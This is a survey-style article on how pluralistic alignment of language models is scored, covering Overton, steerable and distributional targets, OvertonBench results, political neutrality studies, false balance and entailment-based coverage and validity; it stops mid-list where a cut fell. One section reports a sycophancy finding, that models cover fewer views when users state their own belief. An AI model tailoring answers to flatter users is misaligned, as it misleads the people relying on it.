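# Metrics and benchmarks for scoring pluralistic model behaviour

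## Three targets and what it takes to score them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the part of this research that addresses disagreement: people hold different values, so on many questions no single answer would suit them all. Most of the work concerns large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Developers usually finish such a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they liked. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats variation between people as noise.

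"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" splits "pluralistic" into three targets, which later benchmarks and surveys have adopted. Under Overton pluralism, an answer presents the whole range of reasonable views on a question. Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully adopts a view, value or group perspective when a user asks for it. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. Each target needs its own kind of evidence, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the other two.

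### The definitions

The name Overton comes from political science, where the "Overton window" is the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. To carry the idea over to language models, Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" behind it, or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The window for a question x is then

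W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x},

and a model is Overton-pluralistic when its output M(x) equals W(x). The equality cuts both ways. A model fails if it leaves out a reasonable view, which lowers its coverage (the share of the views in the human data that a response represents). It also fails if it adds a view from outside the window, which lowers its validity (the share of the views in the response that the human data support).

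A view counts as reasonable if enough people hold it, even when the evidence is thin, or if some evidence favours it, even when hardly anyone holds it. Neither criterion has a numerical threshold. Sorensen and colleagues also allow further top-down restrictions, such as safety rules. They suggest surveying a population, clustering the replies, polling again on which clusters are reasonable, and dropping those below a minimum level of support. Whoever builds the benchmark chooses that minimum, and the choice affects the score. Suppose a model presents three views and omits a fourth that 3% of respondents support. The model covers all three reasonable views if the minimum is 5%, but only three out of four if it is 2%. A benchmark that counts too many views as reasonable rewards false balance.

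In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified viewpoints by grouping survey participants according to which of one another's statements they agreed with. On gun control they found six viewpoints, one with about 61% of participants and another with about 5%. Both count equally in their main score because the Overton target ignores how common a reasonable view is.

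The steerable definition begins with a set of attributes, such as a culture, a school of political thought or a single value. A response is faithful to an attribute when it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. The second condition is stricter, since many policies are consistent with caring about clean air but far fewer follow from it. An ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma. A population seldom does, because its members disagree, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest something like an Overton window within the group. Someone must also decide which attributes a model should accept, and defining an attribute too broadly can lead to stereotypes.

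For the distributional target, the thing to match is a set of frequencies. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g).

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in the reference group g who give that answer. This target does not reward variety for its own sake. If nineteen people in twenty agree, a faithful model gives their answer about nineteen times in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model matching a population repeats a harmful opinion as often as the population voices it. They also note that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match, and that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether any frequency data exist.

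### One question, three tests

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a local dispute over whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose that half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. These shares and the models that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a model has been tuned to be even-handed. When a user asks the question openly, it sets out all three positions with the arguments for each, so it passes the Overton test. When an evaluator makes it pick one option a hundred times, it picks the expansion with exemptions every time, although only 30% of residents would and half prefer a different one, so it fails the distributional test. When a user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it repeats its survey of the three positions without applying that priority, so it fails the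 steerable test.

Another model answers as a randomly chosen resident would. Over a hundred runs, about fifty answers favour broad expansion, about thirty favour exemptions and about twenty favour current access, which is what the distributional test requires. But a person who asks once sees only one of the three views. When the user adds the condition about mobility, the proportions stay the same, and half the answers recommend broad expansion without explaining how somebody who cannot walk far would reach a pharmacy.

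A model can also follow instructions well but be one-sided without them. Given the mobility condition, it recommends exemptions for disabled drivers and bases them on the stated priority. Without a condition, it argues for broad expansion 100% of the time, although this is only one of three views and 50% of residents hold it.

Sorensen and colleagues apply the Overton definition both to a single response that combines the views and to a set of responses. This complicates scoring the random-draw model, because its hundred runs together include all three positions. Whether the model passes depends on whether the evaluator scores what one reader sees or what all readers see between them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues score single responses, which is closer to the situation of someone who asks a chatbot for help.

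Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always satisfy every definition of pluralism, and they say that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. The two conflict strongly when they apply to the same output, because few residents would answer a question with an even-handed list of three positions. They conflict less when they apply to different outputs. For example, a model could write a balanced essay for a user who wants to think the matter through, and fill in a researcher's questionnaire by choosing options in the same proportions as the residents.

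### Five choices behind a score

Every score depends on five choices: the target, the human reference, how researchers collect the human judgments and the model's responses, the metric, and the averaging rule. Changing any of them can change a model's score. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the first four with every result, and say the averaging rule should follow from the claim.

What a paper measures is a better guide to its target than its title. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) presents a framework for distributional pluralism. According to Wu and Bodhwani, however, the reported metrics measure how much of the space of human responses the model covers and whether its output stays inside that space. Neither metric compares frequencies, so Wu and Bodhwani classify the paper under Overton pluralism, though they mark the decision as borderline.

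The human reference is the people, and the data from them, against which researchers score a model. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three levels:

- An aggregate population is a defined population taken whole, with no split by place or social group. It can be the adults of a single country.
- A country or region is a separate level only where researchers use geography as the condition or the basis of comparison.
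- A subgroup is a part of the population that one or more social or demographic attributes mark off, such as age or religion.

The scheme does not cover predicting what one user prefers. This is personalisation, and success at it does not show that a model represents disagreement among many people.

When groups do not overlap and together include everyone, a weighted sum connects the levels:

P_H(y | x) = Σ w_g(x) · P_H(y | x, g), summed over the groups g,

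where w_g(x) is the share of the population in group g. Suppose that 40% of residents in the car-free example do not drive, and that 80% of these non-drivers want broad expansion, against 30% of drivers. The city-wide share is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, as before. A model that picks broad expansion half the time is exact for the city and wrong for both groups, by 30 percentage points for non-drivers and 20 for drivers. Subgroup references bring such errors to light, but each further split leaves fewer respondents behind each percentage. The sum also breaks down for groups that overlap, such as women and pensioners.

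Three datasets are often used as sources of human data. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the American Trends Panel, a set of US polls run by the Pew Research Center. The dataset gives the share of respondents who chose each answer, both for the US as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. They call it a probe and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, because matching public opinion is not always desirable.

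In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compare a model's answer probabilities with the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. PRISM links each rating to a profile of the participant who gave it. It includes samples matched to the census for the United Kingdom and the United States, but all participants speak English, and the full group leans White, Western and educated.

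Wu and Bodhwani also used their levels to sort the literature. Among 70 papers on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, they found 29 with both a clear target and a human reference grounded in data. A paper that tests two combinations counts twice, so the 29 papers yield 38 assignments.

| Target | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
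| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Wu and Bodhwani warn that these counts describe their corpus, not the whole field, and that the imbalance does not show that one line of research is more mature than another. No second person coded the papers independently, so we don't know how far another reader would agree. Peer-reviewed papers also lean away from Overton pluralism, which has 2 assignments among them, while the other two targets have 10 and 12. The two empty Overton cells reflect a gap in measurement, because the survey found no eligible paper that tests a model against the views that people in a particular country or subgroup support. The empty steerable cell results more from the coding rules, because a request to adopt a general perspective often names no population. PRISM is among the 41 papers outside the grid because individual ratings do not by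 themselves establish a population target.

The elicitation method is how researchers obtain a model's answers. For a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability the model assigns to each option letter, as Santurkar and colleagues do. They can also sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani treat the results of these methods as different quantities and advise against substituting one for another. The Overton target needs longer text, because a model restricted to answering with a letter cannot present several views.

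The comparison rule turns the model's output and the human data into a number. For the Overton window, Sorensen and colleagues propose measures such as precision and recall, which correspond to validity and coverage. For steering, they propose scoring by human annotators or by reward models (models trained to score text) tuned to the relevant attribute. For the distributional target, they propose a distance between two distributions.

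Even within one target, the scoring rule can decide whether a result looks good. Durmus and colleagues gave a model a survey question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure rose to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that option. A rule that rewards movement in the expected direction would count this as a success, even though the model moved further from the Russian figure, from about 30 points too low to about 43 points too high. Across the whole dataset, such prompts brought answers closer to those of the named countries, so the example shows the risk of relying on single questions and on rules that ignore overshooting. Steering gain, the distance to a group's answers before steering minus the distance after it,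 penalises such an overshoot.

The averaging rule reduces many comparisons to one figure. Suppose a model scores 0.9 against a group of 900 respondents and 0.5 against a group of 100. Weighting by respondents gives 0.86, weighting the two groups equally gives 0.70, and reporting only the worst-served group gives 0.50. Wu and Bodhwani consider none of these rules right in general. For a claim about the public as a whole, the weights should reflect the population, while a claim that the model represents every group well should be accompanied by the worst-served group's score of 0.50.

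## Coverage judged by the people who hold each view

Scoring an answer for Overton pluralism requires a list of the reasonable views on the question and a way to decide which of them the answer represents. In OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave both tasks to ordinary people. Participants vote on one another's opinions and are grouped by viewpoint based on their votes. The members of each group then rate how well a model's answer represents their view.

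### From opinions to a score

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, a study of Americans' perceptions of political slant in language models' answers. The other 45 come from PRISM and cover topics such as parenting, working hours and life after death. Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for questions that depend on values and dropped those that need expert knowledge. They recruited 1,208 people in the US through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, and balanced the sample by age, gender, ethnicity and political party.

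Each participant answered three randomly assigned questions, so about 60 people responded to each. They first wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters. Then they read answers from eight models in random order and rated each from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other people. The earliest participants had few statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some from a pilot study and had a language model write others.

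The researchers define viewpoints by votes, so people who vote alike end up in the same cluster, whatever words they used in their own statements. The clustering algorithm, adapted from Polis, a system for mapping opinion in large groups, is a version of k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of several group centres. It compares two people only on statements that both voted on. The number of clusters varies by question because the researchers tried many settings and kept the one that separated the clusters best. In an earlier workshop version with 100 participants, they had grouped people by whether they picked a liberal, conservative or neutral stance. Voting produces much finer divisions, with an average of 9.6 clusters on the political questions and 7.1 on the others.

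As a check, the researchers compared votes within and across clusters. Participants approved 85% and rejected 6% of the statements written by members of their own cluster. For statements written by outsiders, they approved 49% and rejected 38%. Part of this gap exists because the researchers used the same votes to form the clusters. The 49% approval rate shows that the viewpoints overlap a good deal, so "six viewpoints" on a question doesn't mean six incompatible positions.

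The score follows from the ratings. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, the coverage of model M's response is

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) · Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}, summed over the viewpoints y in W(x),

where 1{y ∈ M(x)} equals 1 if the response represents viewpoint y and 0 if it does not. The OvertonScore is the average over n questions:

OvertonScore(M) = (1/n) · Σ Coverage(M, xᵢ).

The weighted variant replaces the equal weights with p_y, the share of participants who hold viewpoint y:

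Weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ p_y · 1{y ∈ M(x)}.

Averaging this over the questions gives the weighted OvertonScore.

OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of the six viewpoints on gun control: the roughly 61% who wanted stricter laws, and the roughly 5% who wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models represented none of the viewpoints, so they scored zero on both measures.

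Under the definition, a response covers a viewpoint if a majority of its holders feel represented, but the computation requires the cluster's mean rating to reach 4, which the scale labels "mostly represented". If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as feeling represented, the mean is the harder test. It can reach 4 only if at least half the cluster gave a 4 or a 5, because each rating of 3 or below has to be offset by at least one 5. Even a large majority may not be enough. If nine people out of ten give a 4 and the tenth gives a 1, the mean is 3.7 and the response gets no credit. The published scores are therefore somewhat lower than the definition implies.

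Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested the threshold by lowering it in steps to 3.6. The same three models stayed on top throughout, but the lower ranks changed more. The median rank correlation with the original order was 0.64 (Kendall's tau), which means that about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped places. They did not try a threshold above 4.

### What the eight models scored

The scores below include an adjustment for how hard each question was.

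| Model | OvertonScore | Weighted OvertonScore |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the unweighted range as 0.35 to 0.41, which means a response represented about three of the seven or eight clusters on a typical question. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. For three newer models, the researchers had a language model predict the ratings.

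The table doesn't reliably show which model is best. DeepSeek V3 leads on the unweighted score, but only Gemma 3 differs significantly from the average. On the weighted score, DeepSeek V3 is significantly above average and Gemma 3 significantly below. The ranking also depends on the questions. On the political ones, o4-mini comes first and DeepSeek V3 comes last.

A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have an OvertonScore of 0.169, and all eight models scored higher. Pooling their responses raises the score to 0.687. The pooled score counts a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight responses satisfied its holders, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were not adequately represented in any of them. It also overstates the coverage a user would normally get, since they would have to read all eight responses.

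The third reference point is a response that covers only the largest cluster on every question. Its weighted score would be 0.524, higher than that of seven of the eight models.

### Why covering only the largest view scores so well

The figure of 0.524 is the average size of the largest cluster, meaning that a little over half the participants share one viewpoint on a typical question. A response that satisfies all of them gets credit for their whole share, so a model that satisfied the largest cluster on every question would score at least 0.524. Each of the seven models that scored lower must have failed to satisfy that cluster on some questions. DeepSeek V3 may also have failed on some and made up the difference by satisfying smaller clusters.

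Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large clusters may be "noisier due to the larger size", which would make the threshold harder to reach. But averages work the other way. The mean of a large group is steadier than the mean of a small one, so one enthusiastic or irritated reader is more likely to decide the result in a small cluster. They also suggest that people who share a viewpoint may disagree about whether a response represents it. That could matter, because a few very low ratings can pull a mean below 4. However, it would explain the result only if large clusters gave lower mean ratings than small ones. In the paper's appendix, larger clusters gave slightly higher ratings across all models and questions (r = 0.249).

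The main scores agree with the appendix. Every model's weighted score is 0.04 to 0.12 higher than its unweighted score, so the responses satisfied large clusters more often than small ones. Cluster size alone does not seem to explain why the models don't score higher.

The eight models' weighted scores average about 0.32 on the political questions, against 0.53 on the questions from PRISM. Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have lower weighted than unweighted scores on the political questions, so they missed large groups in particular. One of these questions was whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote two of the answers on their poster. The answer from o4-mini, that strict rules protect health and slow climate change, satisfied the 49 participants who wanted strict rules. Llama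 4 Maverick recommended "a balanced approach", which satisfied a cluster of three. Each answer satisfied one of the four clusters, so each has a coverage of 0.25, but weighted coverage is 0.80 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the other six models satisfied the group of 49 either.

These ratings suggest that people with a firm position do not feel represented by an answer that hedges. If so, an even-handed model can leave the largest group feeling unrepresented, and the ratings measure agreement as well as inclusion. Two answers to one question are not enough to establish this. A proper test would vary how much space and endorsement each view gets and measure how its holders' ratings change.

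The carbon question also shows why neither way of weighting is enough alone. Three of its four clusters had 49, 8 and 3 members, and the published shares suggest that the fourth had only one. The unweighted score counts that one person as much as the 49. It is closer to the Overton definition, but it relies heavily on the clustering to separate real viewpoints from stray individuals. The weighted score depends less on that separation, but a response can ignore everyone outside the largest cluster and still get 0.80, so a model can do well by telling most people what they already think.

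### Coverage and neutrality

Fairness on political questions can mean coverage or neutrality, and a model's answer can have one without the other. A refusal to answer is neutral but covers no views, and a vague compromise may seem unbiased to both sides while representing hardly anyone's position.

Model Slant measures neutrality as users perceive it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans anonymous answers from two models side by side and asked about their partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 such evaluations by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. The study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025),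 adds that models told to be neutral gave more ambivalent answers, which users perceived as more neutral. But such ambivalence may not satisfy a cluster with a firm view.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the two measures on the seven models and 15 questions that both studies include. Models with higher OvertonScores tended to have more slant (r = −0.41). They take this as further evidence that coverage and neutrality are distinct, and they mention a "potential trade-off" between the two. On their poster, they drop the word "potential" and title the section "Pluralism & Political Neutrality Trade-off".

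Seven models are too few to support that conclusion, since a correlation at least this large would turn up by chance more than one time in three, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50. The paper also reports a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.24, which means that the model with the higher OvertonScore had more slant in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and less in the other eight. o4-mini may account for much of the pattern, since it has the highest OvertonScore on these questions and ranks as the second most slanted model in Model Slant. Even so, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes a general framework for evaluating language models, cites the correlation as "proving" that pluralism is more than producing safe, centrist answers.

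That conclusion is probably right, but it follows from the definitions and from examples such as the refusal, and would hold even if the correlation were zero. Whether improving coverage must reduce neutrality is a separate question, and to answer it researchers would have to change one model's answers and measure both.

### When adding a view costs approval

A more direct challenge to coverage comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They object that OvertonScore "always improves as more perspectives are added", although adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less, and longer answers are harder to read. They propose a different goal, which they call maximum equal approval. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that a response y gets from two opposing sides. First, discard every response that another response beats on one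 side without losing on the other. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. Then choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides:

y* = the response y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

The study covered 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion, gun control and student debt. Each issue had ten prompts, nearly all from real Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote a separate answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. All answers had a target or limit of about 150 words. The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues, read one answer on each and rated it on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve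 of this AI response". Ratings ran from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with plain agreement at 0.75.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
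| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Among answers on the Pareto frontier, the balanced answer came closest to equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Conservatives and liberals each gave it about 0.06 less approval than an answer that took their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, including 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

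A defender of coverage can accept all these figures and still think the trade-off worthwhile. When GPT replaced a purely conservative argument with the balanced answer, average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives but rose from 0.48 to 0.69 among liberals. Replacing a purely liberal argument gave almost identical numbers, with the sides reversed. Fairness ratings fell by 2% at most, so most people who would have preferred an answer on their own side could still recognise a balanced one as fair.

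The cause of the loss is also uncertain. Since the answers were all about the same length, a balanced answer had to shorten each side's case to make room for the other. Readers may have disliked seeing the opposing view, or wanted the arguments that were cut. An answer that kept one side's full case and added the other's would separate these explanations. It would also test the claim about length, which this design can't do because the answers barely differ in length.

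The objection also applies more to OvertonScore's formula than to the way OvertonBench computes it. Under the formula, adding a view to an answer can never lower the number of views it contains. But OvertonBench relies on ratings by the people who hold each view. If a new paragraph annoys people in a cluster and lowers their mean rating from 4.1 to 3.9, the response no longer counts as covering that cluster's view. The benchmark score therefore already reflects some of the drawback that Stray and colleagues have in mind, but only when a cluster's mean rating falls below the threshold.

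Equal approval also has a gap, because the study divides each issue into only two sides. On gun control, one of the six clusters in OvertonBench wanted both regulation and broad gun rights. If people in that cluster have to pick one of two sides, their approval is averaged with that side's, and an answer can get equal approval without mentioning their position. The definition can be extended to more than two sides, but someone then has to decide which ones to count.

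Participants in the study also rated the statement "This AI response includes my view", and these ratings rose and fell with their approval. Stray and colleagues conclude that all their statements measure a single underlying attitude. If they are right, both approaches have a problem, because a question about representation may partly measure whether people like the answer. This would help explain why hedged answers did badly with the largest clusters in OvertonBench.

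The threshold of 4 on a five-point scale corresponds to 0.75 here. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 and 0.69, so by that standard they would cover neither side. Even among the people each argued for, the liberal argument only just reached 0.75 and the conservative one fell short at 0.74. The comparison is rough, because one study measures approval and the other representation, and they group people differently. Still, it suggests that a score of 0.4 on OvertonBench partly reflects how rarely people rate any political answer highly.

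### False balance

Coverage also raises a worry about truth. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of biased writing in the news, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. Giving both sides is sound on matters of opinion but becomes a problem when writers extend it to facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats false balance as a form of political bias because it lends a fringe view undue legitimacy.

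Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. Coverage alone does not guard against this, so they pair it with validity, the share of the answer's views that people support.

Suppose people hold six views and an answer presents five, four of which are among the six. Its coverage is 4/6 and its validity is 4/5. If the model adds three fringe theories that none of the participants hold, coverage stays at 4/6 but validity falls to 4/8. OvertonBench reports no validity score, so the extra theories would lower the model's score only if they put readers off.

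Validity identifies views without supporters, but false balance can also involve views with many supporters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues limit this problem by choosing questions about values, but some of their questions are partly factual, such as whether aliens exist or whether social media harms young people. A cluster of participants can be wrong about the facts, and an answer that leaves them feeling unrepresented may be better.

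Stray and colleagues would include a position if enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is. They suggest a rule from work on proportional representation: if an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population should be represented by one of them. With six positions the threshold is about 17%, so the 5% with mixed views on gun control would not be guaranteed a place. The rule keeps out fringe views but would admit a popular falsehood. They reply that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that leaving out a large faction is also dangerous.

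Participants in the study rarely complained about false balance. They gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers, and a language model that sorted their comments found the complaint in 10% of those cases. That is about one balanced answer in 250. All 20 issues depend on values, so the figure is weak evidence about questions with a factual answer.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found that none retreated into false balance when the user was sceptical about science. The Llama model instead asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often. A judge that scored false balance from 0 to 3 registered almost no change, and only finer measures of the wording showed how the models differed. A benchmark that adds a penalty for false balance would need a similarly fine measure. None of these models had been trained for coverage,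 though, and such training could make false balance more likely.

One remedy is to state how much support each view has. On gun control, a model could describe all six positions and add that about six in ten people in the survey wanted stricter laws, while one in twenty took the mixed position. This would include the small group without implying that opinion divides evenly. An evaluator could score this separately from coverage by comparing the stated shares with the survey. The shares would have to be accurate, since *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* also lists unfounded claims of consensus as a form of bias.

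*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) takes a step in this direction for medical decisions. It scores whether an answer mentions the values that favour each choice, and separately how much emphasis it gives them. One version weights the choices by how physicians responded to the same cases. Coverage in this version averaged 0.85, but a bare mention of a value counted as coverage. The emphasis score is necessary because an answer could score well on coverage and still give most of its space to a minor consideration.

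An answer should report how many people believe a claim separately from how well the evidence supports it. A reader told only that 40% of people believe a claim may take that as a sign of merit, even if the evidence is strongly against it. Adding a clear correction may not be enough. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites a 2020 study by Barrera and colleagues for the finding that a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it. It may be safer to leave verifiably false claims out of the list of reasonable views and accept that the people who believe them will give the answer a low rating.

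## Coverage scored from the text by software and model judges

OvertonBench needed more than a thousand paid participants to score eight models, and scoring another model the same way would take new ratings. Most other coverage scores compare texts instead. Researchers compile a list of views and use software to check which of them a model's answer contains. This is practical to repeat after every training run, but software can only detect whether the answer resembles a written version of a view, not whether people who hold that view would judge that the answer represents it. The score therefore depends on who wrote the list and on how close a resemblance counts as a match.

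### Entailment against a list of values

One text entails another if someone who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. "Parents should decide when their child gets a phone" roughly entails "families may make their own choices", but not "phones harm children's sleep". Entailment software estimates the probability that one text entails another. To score coverage, researchers pair a model's answer with each value on a fixed list.

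*Modular Pluralism* (2024) combines several small models, each trained on text from a different community, with a larger model that merges their comments into one answer. *VITAL* (2025) is a dataset for testing pluralism in healthcare. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, both projects check answers for the values in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values, rights and duties at stake in everyday situations. Both also have people or GPT-4 pick the more pluralistic of two answers. These comparisons can rank two systems but don't show how many views either one left out.

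A language model wrote the values in Value Kaleidoscope, and people then reviewed them. A high score means that an answer mentions considerations the model proposed and reviewers accepted. It does not show that the answer covers the views of any particular population.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used the Modular Pluralism procedure to test small models they had trained to present many views. Their test set has 2,000 situations from a cleaned version of the same data, each with at least five listed perspectives. They report the average entailment probability, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the percentage of examples that score above 33. On situations with five perspectives, their version of Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 54.6, with 88.0% of examples above the cut-off. Modular Pluralism averaged 42.7, with 57.6% above the cut-off.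 These percentages are shares of examples that pass a fairly low cut-off, so the 88.0% is not a measure of coverage.

They also repeated the evaluation with two other entailment models. These are the average scores on situations with ten perspectives:

| Entailment model | Modular Pluralism | Trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Trained Qwen 2.5 3B | Trained Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evaluation | 37.2 | 39.3 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
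| RoBERTa | 26.0 | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 43.0 | 45.4 | 48.9 | 51.3 |

Modular Pluralism scores from 26.0 to 43.0 depending on the entailment model used, so an entailment score means little without that model's name. Fu and colleagues' models beat Modular Pluralism by a wide margin under every configuration on the five-perspective situations. On the ten-perspective ones, Modular Pluralism has a higher average than two of their three trained models when RoBERTa does the scoring, which contradicts their conclusion that their models win under every configuration.

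### Claims taken from real discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, a method that takes its list of views from comments in online discussions. It breaks each comment into atomic claims, each expressing a single opinion. For example, "tipping is unfair to customers and lets employers underpay staff" contains two. The method then groups claims that make the same point and summarises each group. A model's answer covers a group if an entailment check finds the group's opinion in the answer, and coverage is the share of groups found.

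The accompanying dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 threads from Reddit, so the list is based on opinions that people actually expressed, unlike Value Kaleidoscope. But Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public, and a peer reviewer of the paper pointed out that they are disproportionately male. In reply, Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit.

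The main finding concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Models covered less of a discussion when the prompt included the user's own belief than when it didn't. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark of neutral questions and still give a narrower answer to users who first say what they think, as people often do.

This comparison is more reliable than the coverage levels. If the entailment check tends to miss indirectly worded opinions, it will miss them in both conditions, and much of the error will cancel out. The levels depend fully on the check, and the reviewers asked for evidence that it works. Mundada and colleagues replied that they had since asked people to evaluate the matches and that their findings held. The area chair, who summarised the reviews, also asked whether readers find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. That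 is a separate question, because readers might still feel that an answer dismissed their opinion even if the software matched every claim correctly.

### Validity and duplicate views

Once software has split an answer into views, it can calculate validity as well as coverage. If C is the set of distinct views in the answer, then

Validity = (number of views in C that match a view in the human reference) / |C|.

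Suppose a survey about phones in schools finds five views: ban them all day, ban them only in lessons, let teachers decide, let parents decide, or allow them freely. A short answer presents the first three. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its validity is 3/3, or 1. A longer answer adds five proposals to these three. One is to let parents decide, and the other four, such as charging pupils a fee to bring a phone, have no support in the survey. Coverage rises to 4/5, or 0.8, while validity falls to 4/8, or 0.5.

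In this case, the model gains because one of its many guesses is right; the unsupported proposals don't raise coverage themselves. With loose matching software, however, an unsupported proposal can raise coverage directly. If the software wrongly matches the fee to "allow them freely", it counts the fifth view as covered. Coverage becomes 1 and validity 5/8, or about 0.63. Judged by coverage alone, the longer answer would seem perfect.

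Duplicates distort both coverage and validity. If the survey list contains "ban phones all day" and also "no phones from the first bell to the last", it has six entries for five views. One sentence in the short answer then matches both entries, and coverage rises from 3/5 to 4/6. Duplicates in an answer can inflate validity. If the longer answer repeats each of its four supported views in other words, 8 of its 12 statements have support, and validity rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 although the answer contains no new views.

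Deduplication therefore has to happen on both sides. Fu and colleagues cleaned their reference lists by having language models vote on whether similar entries meant the same thing. The share of situations with no redundant entries rose from 48.0% to 90.8%. To compare a model's answer with the cleaned list, they convert each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Their software then pairs statements one to one:

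1. It masks words from the question, since almost every statement about phones in schools will mention phones and schools.
2. It looks for a statement in the answer and an entry in the reference that are each other's closest match.
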